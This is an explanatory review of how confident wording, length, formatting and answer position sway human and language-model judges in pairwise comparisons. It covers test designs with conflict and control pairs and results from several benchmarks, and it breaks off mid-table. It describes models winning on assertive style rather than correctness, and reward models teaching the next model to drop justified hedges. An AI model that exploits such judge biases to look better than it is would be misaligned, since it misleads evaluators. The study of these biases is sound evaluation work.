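# Telling competence from confident style when language model outputs are compared in pairs

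## How pairwise judgements work and where style enters

In pairwise comparison, a judge evaluates language models by seeing two answers to the same prompt and deciding which is better. The judge may be a person or another language model. Researchers and developers combine many verdicts into rankings and also use them to train new models. The method suits open-ended tasks that have no answer key, such as explaining an idea or giving advice. Its weakness is that an answer can win on style, for instance through confident wording or a tidy list. A judge can also miss a real difference and call the two answers equal.

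The best-known early demonstration is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Several groups were then training small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply, and some reported near parity. To test this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues further trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations from public sources. Then 71 crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's own answers on 255 prompts. The workers did not know which model had written which answer, the order was random, and they could call the two equal. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

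Tests with known answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, its imitation version 15 and ChatGPT 31. The imitation model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but got the substance completely wrong.

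The 70% counts ties as well as wins, so it does not mean that raters usually preferred the imitation. Some of the approval was also deserved, because the imitation models stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this more openly in the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, but still find that more imitation data did not close the gap in capability. Narrow imitation worked better, and training only on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised the score to 27. The models are long obsolete, but it still matters that crowd verdicts and accuracy tests disagreed about the same systems.

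Later evidence is more favourable to the method. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, turned five benchmarks with known answers into free-form questions and asked model judges, without the answer key, to pick which of two answers they were more confident was correct. On four of the five, the resulting ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking, and correcting for style changed the rankings little. However, these judges were told to look for correctness, while the crowd workers of 2023 rated overall quality. A ranking also pools thousands of verdicts, so it can closely match the accuracy ranking even though many single verdicts have little to do with correctness. In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong.

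### Pairwise and pointwise judgement

In a pairwise judgement, a judge decides which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In a pointwise judgement, the judge sees one answer alone and either scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. Some pairwise formats let the judge declare a tie if the two answers are equally good. A forced choice requires the judge to prefer one.

Both formats have known faults. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that pointwise scores vary between raters who read the scale differently, and that a judge who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with when the differences are subtle. Pairwise judgement provides that comparison but can amplify unimportant differences, and it can produce circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To measure the amplification, they had four open-weight models choose between pairs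 of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with about 9% when the same judges scored the answers one at a time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a related mismatch. When two model judges gave competing answers pointwise scores, the scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, but the winner was often unstable where the scores nearly matched. Pointwise judgement is not always safer, though. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Remeli and Hardt had a fairly weak model mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and the resulting ranking put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. Pairwise verdicts from the same model cut that to 20%. Comparing answers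 side by side makes small differences in substance easier to notice, as well as differences in tone.

### Who judges, and what the verdicts are for

Human raters may be experts, paid crowd workers or members of the public. The best-known public system is Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024). A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked users to compare answers rather than score them because they saw no practical way to get a large and varied public to use the same grading scale. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

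Model judges are cheaper and faster than human judges. A developer gives a language model the prompt, the two answers and some instructions, then reads its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments. Replacing people with a model does not by itself stop style from influencing the verdict. In the imitation study, GPT-4's judgements showed the same trends as those of the crowd workers.

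Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena turn the verdicts into public rankings, and developers use them to choose between models or to advertise one. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI cited its model's fifth place on the Arena leaderboard. It also cited an in-house comparison in Chinese against a version of ChatGPT, in which its model won 65.4% of the time, tied 17.6% and lost 17.0%. Developers also use pairwise verdicts to train a reward model, which learns to give any answer a score, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, that shapes how the next model writes, whereas an error in a leaderboard misinforms its readers.

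### Competence and style

Competence is how well an answer does what the prompt asks, above all whether it is correct. Style covers the features that can change while the content stays the same, such as tone, length, formatting and displayed citations. Assertive wording states a claim without qualification, while hedged wording marks it as uncertain with phrases like "I think" or "probably".

Suppose a prompt asks whether sound travels faster in air or in water. One answer is "Sound travels faster in air. Water is denser and slows the waves down." The other is "I think it travels faster in water, probably about four times as fast." The hedged answer is right, but a judge who does not know the physics sees a firm claim with a reason next to something that looks like a guess, and may well pick the wrong one. This is a conflict pair, in which the worse answer has the more persuasive style. If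 the correct answer is instead paired with a copy of itself without the hedges, the two form a same-content pair, and any consistent preference between them measures the effect of style alone.

Style and content sometimes overlap. A summary may be longer because it contains more facts, which makes its length partly content. Clear wording helps a reader understand, and a hedge can carry information. Hedging is calibrated when the expressed doubt matches the real chance of error, so that a reader knows which claims to check. In the example above, the hedges are a small fault because they express doubt about a settled fact. In an answer about an uncertain medical diagnosis, leaving out the hedges would be the fault. Style is therefore part of quality when it helps the reader understand the answer or trust it to the right degree, but not when it raises trust without making the answer more accurate.

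Published grading criteria differ in how they treat style. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), on training models with written lists of criteria, includes style as a criterion but holds that factual correctness must outweigh it. The criteria that Moonshot AI used in training Kimi K2 forbid phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that this may favour answers that appear confident "even in contexts involving ambiguity or subjectivity". A judge who follows such criteria will mark down a well-calibrated hedge, so an evaluator has to decide how much to value hedging before calling a preference for assertive answers a bias.

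### From verdicts to scores

Most leaderboards need one number per model, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model a strength, written θ, and links strengths to verdicts as follows:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. In practice, the analyst starts with the verdicts and looks for the strengths that fit them best. If model A beats model B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100, the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. The differences in strength are the natural logarithms of these odds, about 1.10 and 0.41. Setting C at zero gives B a strength of 0.41 and A a strength of 1.50. The formula then gives A about an 82% chance of beating C, although nobody has compared the two.

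This calculation uses only the verdicts. If B beat C 60 times, its lead is 0.41, whether it won because its answers were more often correct or because its answers, though only as often correct as C's, looked more assured.

### A model of the perceived difference

To keep the two explanations apart, it helps to write down what a single verdict depends on:

perceived difference = quality difference + (weight of style × style difference) + random noise

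Each difference is the value for answer A minus the value for answer B, and the noise is everything that varies from one reading to the next. In a forced choice, the judge picks A when the total is above zero and B when it is below. If ties are allowed, a total close to zero may produce one, though weaker judges also call answers equal for other reasons.

If the noise follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the equation becomes the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra term for style. If A is one unit better than B but one unit less assertive, A wins 73% of the time with a style weight of zero, 62% with a weight of 0.5, and 38% with a weight of 1.5, at which point the worse answer usually wins. The same style weight does the most harm when the answers are close in quality. If A is three units better instead of one, it wins 82% of the time even with a weight of 1.5.

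The equation measures everything in units of real quality, so a rater who cannot check facts will show a large style weight and a lot of noise, because correctness has little effect on their verdict. Such a rater has low resolution, meaning a poor ability to pick the better answer when the difference is real but not large.

The weight judges give to style also changes with the task. Norman and colleagues tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts, and found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found a correlation of about 0.25 when four model judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b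 served as judges in both studies. When Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to the same length budget, the longer one won only 57%. Some longer summaries may have won the original comparisons because they contained more content, so 74% is an upper estimate of the effect of length as style.

### Position bias

Position bias also influences the judgement. It is a tendency to prefer the answer in one position, first or second, regardless of its content, and the equation represents it as a fixed bonus for that position. Swapping the answers cannot change which is better, so a judge who prefers A in one order and B in the other has made at least one mistake. The evaluator can detect this without knowing which answer is better.

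Zarei and colleagues found that when judges had to choose between two summaries of similar length, swapping the order changed which summary they preferred in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and up to 53% for the least consistent. The favoured position was usually the one next to the source article, and for three of the four judges it changed when the article moved from the end of the prompt to the beginning. Judges also differ in which position they favour and how strongly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once, while the counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38.

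Norman and colleagues measured the bias as the distance between one position's share of wins and one half. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, meaning one position won about 69% of the time. Frontier models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. Claude Haiku 4.5 was heavily biased on summaries but scored only 0.041 here, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another. A judge that favoured the first position on half the pairs and the second on the rest would score zero, even though its verdicts would keep changing when the order was swapped. Evaluators therefore also report the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a swap. Newer judges can also be inconsistent. In exploratory tests in *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave matching verdicts in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question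 and the experiment, though some of the mismatches may involve ties.

Position matters most when the judge has little other basis for choosing, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes in its review of earlier work. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, although its judges compared finance questions rather than answers. Swapping the order reversed 28% of the verdicts with the lowest confidence margin, 11% of those in the middle and 2% of those with the highest. The equation predicts this, since a fixed bonus can change a verdict only when the other terms nearly cancel.

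Repeating a comparison in the same order does not expose position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but still heavily favoured one position. Randomising the order, as in the 2023 crowd study, spreads the advantage evenly across the models but leaves single verdicts unreliable. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of judgements and corrects only for position. Assertive wording stays with its answer when the order changes, so a judge drawn to it can choose the same wrong answer both times and look consistent.

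## Testing a model judge for a preference for confident wording

An evaluator can test whether a model judge favours assertive wording by rewording an answer without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general procedure of this kind, called CALM, for twelve biases. The judge compares two answers, another language model rewrites one of them (for example by padding it), and the judge compares them again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. A preference for assertive wording is not among the twelve, but the procedure is well suited to testing for it.

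### Building the pairs

The evaluator takes questions with known answers and writes four answers to each: a correct one and an incorrect one, each in assertive and hedged wording. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the assertive answers are "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", and the hedged answers are "I think the capital is Canberra" and "I think the capital is Sydney".

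Three of the possible pairs matter most. The two Canberra answers, both correct, form a same-content pair, as do the two Sydney answers, both incorrect. The hedged Canberra answer and the assertive Sydney answer form a conflict pair.

A same-content pair has a quality difference of zero in the equation for the perceived difference, so only style, position and noise can decide the verdict. A judge with little noise will pick the assertive answer nearly every time, even if it gives style very little weight. A 99% preference on same-content pairs therefore shows that the preference exists, but not that it is strong. The conflict pair measures its strength, because the assertive wording has to outweigh a difference in correctness.

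A judge can also get a conflict pair wrong out of ignorance. If it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will pick Sydney however the answers are worded. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a judgement error, and uses "judgement bias" only for verdicts that change with wording or context while the quality of the answers stays the same. An evaluator can separate the two by adding control pairs, in which a correct and an incorrect answer are worded with equal confidence. If a judge picks the right answer in 90% of control pairs and 80% of conflict pairs, wording has lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points.

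The set also needs the reverse of the conflict pair, an assertive correct answer against a hedged incorrect one. Without it, a judge that always chose the hedged answer would get a perfect score. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran CALM's tests on a new type of judge that returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the accuracy of a typical judge of this type from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%.

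A model judge changes some of its verdicts when it is given the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes caused by repetition. If a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts on an identical prompt but only 88% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for about eight percentage points.

### When the judge has a reference answer

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, used this design in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. They started from 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a deliberately wrong alternative. With four answers per question in each language variety, they had 5,120 items. Every answer was a single sentence from a fixed template, and the hedged versions added a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", or its equivalent. The judge was GPT-4o-mini,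 and its prompt always included the reference answer.

In the pointwise part, the judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect and was right on 99.8% of the items. It accepted 99.92% of the correct hedged answers and 99.84% of the correct assertive ones, so hedging did not make it less likely to accept a correct answer. The judge made ten errors, none caused by hedging. Seven arose because the test counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon, two probably came from a faulty Hindi item about Thailand's currency, and one was an isolated mistake in Bengali.

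In the pairwise part, the same judge picked the more correct of two answers or declared a tie. It saw each pair once, in random order.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the right verdict was a tie, but the judge declared one only four times in 1,280 comparisons. It was able to use that option, as it declared a tie in 89% of the pairs with two incorrect answers. Assertive wording therefore decided the verdict when both answers were correct, but it almost never outweighed correctness, since the judge chose the assertive false answer only twice in the conflict pairs.

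The judge may have favored the answer whose format was closer to that of the reference answer. The reference is short and direct, so an assertive sentence resembles it more than a hedged one does. When neither answer matches the reference, neither has this advantage, which would explain the many ties between incorrect answers. Datta and Baitalik raise this explanation and do not claim a general bias against hedging. A judge of overall quality could reasonably mark down a hedge about a settled fact, but this judge was asked to compare correctness, and the two answers were equally correct.

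In an earlier pilot of 80 items from five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). When Datta and Baitalik read through the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences that the judge could plausibly have misread. They simplified the templates and added automatic checks for problems such as unexpected scripts, unusual lengths and wrong answers that accidentally contained the right one. On the full set, the pointwise penalty for hedging disappeared. The pairwise preference appeared in both the pilot and the full set, and it remained after they removed the 101 items that the checks had flagged. Evaluators who build such a test should therefore have fluent speakers read the hedged versions before concluding that the judge is biased against hedging.

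The result comes from one small judge, one prompt and one-sentence answers. The biggest limitation is that the judge saw a reference answer. It could therefore spot "Sydney" as wrong without knowing anything about Australia, whereas people mostly use pairwise judgement for prompts that have no answer key. Two reversals in 1,280 pairs is therefore close to a best case.

### When the judge has to know the answer

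Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave judges no reference answer in the pairwise part of EMBER, the benchmark they present in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took 823 instructions, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, and had GPT-4o write a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to each. GPT-4o then added phrases to the answers without changing their claims, and people checked the results. It used 20 common hedges and 20 common expressions of certainty, such as "I am confident" and "undoubtedly", in proportion to how often language models use them. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer.

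EMBER's wording is thus hedged, plain or emphatic. The assertive answers in Datta and Baitalik's test were plain statements, so the last column below is the closest match to their conflict pairs. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Both answers plain | Correct hedged, incorrect emphatic | Correct hedged, incorrect plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 52.2 | 46.8 |
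| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.3 | 88.3 |

Wording overrode correctness in this test, and far more often in the weaker judges. Llama-3-8B lost 25 points when the incorrect answer was emphatic and 30 when it was plain. In the plain case, it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. GPT-4o lost three and five points, respectively.

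The three-point loss is small but real. Compared with plain wording, the conflict wording turned 3.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts from right to wrong (about 30 pairs) and 0.6% from wrong to right (about 5 pairs). In a test of 100 pairs, the same rates would turn about four verdicts wrong and one right, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting an effect this small in a strong judge requires many hundreds of pairs.

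All five judges did better when the incorrect answer was emphatic than when it was plain, so they were penalising emphatic phrases slightly, as well as penalising hedges strongly. Some of the emphatic phrases, such as "Confidence level: high", are odd additions to a short answer. Plain statements were the safest wording in this test, though a developer who reads only the conflict column might conclude that judges reward emphasis.

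Lee and colleagues also tried changing the prompt to warn the judges that such phrases "may be deceiving", or to ask them to reason before giving a verdict. Both changes made the judges more robust, but neither removed the effect.

### Open-ended answers and newer judges

Zhou and colleagues used pairs in which people had preferred one answer, rather than answers that are simply right or wrong. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases, including assertiveness. To test for assertiveness, they sampled 500 pairs and had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the preferred answer less assertive and the rejected one more assertive. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and they kept only the 351 pairs for which its choice matched the original human preference.

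They report the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became incorrect after the rewriting. They exclude pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, to separate bias from error. For assertiveness, the share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini, 17.7% for Qwen3-8B and 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It ranged from 26% to 68% for four models fine-tuned specifically for judging, with Prometheus-7B the highest, and from 6% to 28% for seven reward models.

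Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not reliably predict resistance to assertive wording. Selene-1-Mini, one of the specialised judges, was right on 80.1% of the original pairs but lost 43.8% of its correct verdicts when the pairs were reworded. Qwen3-8B was less accurate, at 75.5%, but lost only 17.7%. A judge's score on a standard benchmark therefore cannot replace a test with reworded pairs.

These figures may be too low because the filter removed pairs on which a strong model judge disagreed with the human preference. Some of those may have been the pairs in which the new wording was most persuasive, which would make the remaining test too easy. The figures may also be too high, because the measure counts only changes from right to wrong and does not subtract ordinary instability. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to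 right, so part of its 5.9% may have nothing to do with assertiveness. Prometheus-7B changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

To make judges resist such cues, Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on data that included pairs in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature. Averaged over all twelve biases, the share of correct verdicts lost to bias fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those pairs reduced it only to 20.7%, but gave slightly better results on all four general tests of judging.

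In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges and remedies that need fewer resources. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and had a language model rewrite the incorrect answers to sound certain and the correct ones to sound tentative. The judges had to choose one answer without seeing a reference answer.

The experiment compared an ordinary prompt with two remedies. One warns the judge that confident wording can be attractive and tells it not to mark down answers for phrases like "I think". The other, called self-debiasing, has the judge check its own verdict for signs of bias and then decide again. The table gives the percentages of correct verdicts.

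| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning in the prompt | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made only five errors in 500 pairs, which left little to improve. For the other two judges, the remedies roughly halved the errors, from 38 to about 20 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to about 18 for Gemma. The warning requires less compute because it needs no further calls to the model. A separate model that other researchers had trained to detect different biases did not help, and it lowered the scores of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma by about one point each.

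These figures do not show how much of the error came from wording, because Yin and colleagues give no result for the same pairs in neutral wording. Some of the 38 errors may come from misconceptions that gpt-oss-120b would have accepted in any form. The rewriting may also have been uneven. In the example they print, the false answer begins "It is an indisputable fact", while the correct answer, which was meant to be hedged, contains no hedge.

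The improvement is also hard to interpret because the more tentative answer was meant to be the correct one in every pair, so a judge that responded to the warning by favouring tentative answers would also have improved. Only the reverse pairs, with an assertive correct answer and a hedged incorrect one, could show whether the warning made the judges ignore wording or merely made them prefer tentative wording. An evaluator who adds such a warning to a judge's prompt should test the judge on those pairs before relying on the warning.

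### Longer texts with the same content

A one-sentence answer contains little for a judge to assess besides the hedge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used longer texts. They had a language model write two summaries of the same document with the same meaning, then made one more assertive without changing its facts. Five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters compared the summaries and could declare a tie. The change in how often the assertive summary won measures the effect of the wording.

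When judges were asked directly for a verdict, the assertive summary's share of wins rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the judges gave undeserved credit for an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. In the third format, the judges wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. This reduced the shift to between zero and two points.

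Even before any rewording, judges using the evidence-first format called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs ties, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never did. Ties were correct here because the summaries had the same content. But a judge that called nearly every pair a tie would also have shown almost no shift, and the assertiveness test couldn't identify such a judge because it included no pairs with a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, so a difference of two or three points between judges may be due to chance.

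### Why the results differ

Assertive wording beat correctness in anywhere from two of 1,280 pairs to more than half of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. Much of this variation fits the equation for the perceived difference, in which style does the most harm when the quality difference is small. The difference looks large to a judge that knows the answer or has it in the prompt, and small to an unsure judge. This would explain why GPT-4o lost so much less than Llama-3-8B on the same pairs.

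Lukassen and colleagues observed the same pattern in judges that report probabilities. In most of their tests, an irrelevant cue changed 30% of the verdicts that a judge had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception and changed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge from 99% to 42%. However, both answers in those pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, advantages that an emotional rewrite can easily remove. Lukassen and colleagues did not test assertive wording, so its effect could be closer to that of emotional tone or to that of the weaker cues.

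Even with a reference answer, a judge may reject correct answers more often when they are hedged. In the pointwise part of EMBER, judges had the reference and marked single answers as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording but only 73.7% when they were hedged, and Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo showed no such penalty, nor did Datta and Baitalik's judge, which also had the reference.

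The hedges themselves are the most likely cause. Datta and Baitalik used mild ones such as "I think". About a fifth of the hedges in Lee and colleagues' test were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I cannot say for certain", and others were "I don't know" and "seems unlikely". A judge might treat an answer that opens this way as a refusal, or even as a denial of the claim that follows. Human annotators with the same reference answers were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), so the claims were still recognisable. Nobody has run the same judge on both sets of hedges, which would settle the question. Until then, an evaluator should use hedges that the models under comparison actually produce, and report results for mild and strong ones separately.

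The judges in the same-content tests may give assertive wording similar weight, even though their results differ widely. GPT-4o-mini preferred the assertive sentence in 99.7% of pairs, while the assertive summaries gained 14 points at most. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the hedge, so even a slight preference can decide every pair. Paraphrased summaries also differ in many other small ways that can influence the verdict.

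### Reading a result

Running all the pairs lets an evaluator distinguish two faults. A judge that favours the assertive answer in same-content pairs, but does as well on conflict pairs as on control pairs, uses assertiveness only to break ties. A judge that does worse on conflict pairs than on control pairs sometimes lets wording override correctness, and the gap between the two scores shows how often. Datta and Baitalik's judge had almost only the first fault, while Llama-3-8B clearly had the second.

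A preference for confident wording that only breaks ties can badly distort a ranking of models, though it is harmless if the evaluator just wants to know which of two answers is correct. Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and always sounds assertive, while model B is right on 90% and always hedges, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of the questions, only A on 8%, only B on 18%, and neither on 2%. If the judge picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and the assertive answer when both are, A wins 80% of the comparisons and B only 18%, even though B is more accurate.

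Hedging had a similar effect when Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons in plain wording but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. This drop of 36 percentage points is about twice the drop with the same judge on pairs with exactly one correct answer. Here both answers could be right or both wrong, which leaves more room for wording to affect the verdict.

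Allowing the judge to call a tie helps only if it uses that option, and GPT-4o-mini did not when both answers were correct. If the verdicts are used to train a reward model, even a preference for confident wording that only breaks ties teaches the next model to drop its hedges, including justified ones.

A reversal of correctness also makes single verdicts wrong, so a tie option does not solve it. A reference answer or a stronger judge usually reduces it, and a warning in the prompt may help if the judge can already recall the facts. The control pairs, in which both answers are plainly worded, show how much these remedies could achieve. Llama-3-8B chose the wrong answer in 23% of EMBER's control pairs, and removing the effect of style would not correct those verdicts.

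## Testing whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones

Control pairs show how often a judge picks the wrong answer for lack of knowledge, but they use short factual questions, which are easy for current models. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will compare physics solutions or code. A harder test needs difficult questions with known answers, and wrong answers that look as good as the right ones.

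### Building pairs from one model's answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to build test pairs from any questions whose answers a program can check. A strong model answers each question several times, and the program marks the answers. The evaluator keeps the questions on which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Using GPT-4o as the strong model, the researchers built 350 pairs from college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests.

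Using answers from two different models would make the test easier for reasons unrelated to correctness. The weaker model's mistakes might be obvious, the two models' styles might differ, and a judge might favour answers it wrote itself. Two attempts by the same model have much the same style, and the small remaining differences in length or tone give a judge little help.

The answers must also be marked carefully. Some of GPT-4o's answers contained the right solution in the wrong format, so the program marked them as incorrect. A judge could have matched the program's marks on these answers by noticing the format. Tan and colleagues had a second model check each solution regardless of format, and discarded the answers that the model and the program marked differently.

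Pairs of this kind are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them, since they come from questions it cannot answer reliably. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while four other judges lost one to seven percentage points. An evaluator comparing several judges should therefore generate the pairs with a model that is not one of the judges.

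Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts or two ties counted as errors. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A score below 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that the judge prefers wrong answers. In the first published results, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. The best judge, o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

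### Current scores

Newer judges do much better. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same 350 pairs in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer in 96.4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, GPT-5.4 in 81.2% and GPT-4o in 66.7%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair and left ties out of the score. That difference probably explains why GPT-4o scored ten points higher, but the top scores rose by far more. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these models may do better in normal use.

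The same experiment shows why agreement with human preferences cannot replace a test of correctness. After a correction for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where a verdict counts as right if it matches a person's, but twentieth on JudgeBench. The corrected scores were also spread more than four times as widely on JudgeBench, so there were large differences in the judges' ability to recognise a correct answer that did not show on MT-Bench.

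JudgeBench is now too easy to separate the best judges. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is about three pairs. The recipe is still useful, but an evaluator choosing between strong judges should apply it to harder questions and use a stronger model to answer them.

### Crossing correctness with style

JudgeBench holds style roughly constant, so it cannot measure how much style influences the judges it tests. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both style and correctness. It tests reward models and counts the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

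One test uses about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has one good and one bad answer, and each answer has three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat prompts, the bad answer contains a planted factual error. For example, the correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the incorrect sentence 4.66.

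Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version produces nine combinations:

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Same style | Style favours the incorrect answer | Style favours the incorrect answer |
| **Correct, detailed** | Style favours the correct answer | Same style | Style favours the incorrect answer |
| **Correct, formatted** | Style favours the correct answer | Style favours the correct answer | Same style |

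The cells on the diagonal are control pairs. If the judge prefers rich formatting, the cells above the diagonal are conflict pairs, and in the cells below it the preference helps the judge reach the right verdict. A reward model that relies on content should do well in all three groups, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, while one that relies on length or formatting does well below the diagonal and badly above it.

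A judge's accuracy on the diagonal measures how well it recognises correct content when style gives no help. Its accuracy below the diagonal minus its accuracy above the diagonal measures its style preference. The table gives both measures for four of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, with accuracy in percentages and style preference in percentage points.

| Reward model | Style favours correct answer | Same style (accuracy) | Style favours incorrect answer | Style preference |
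|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | +42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | +24.9 |
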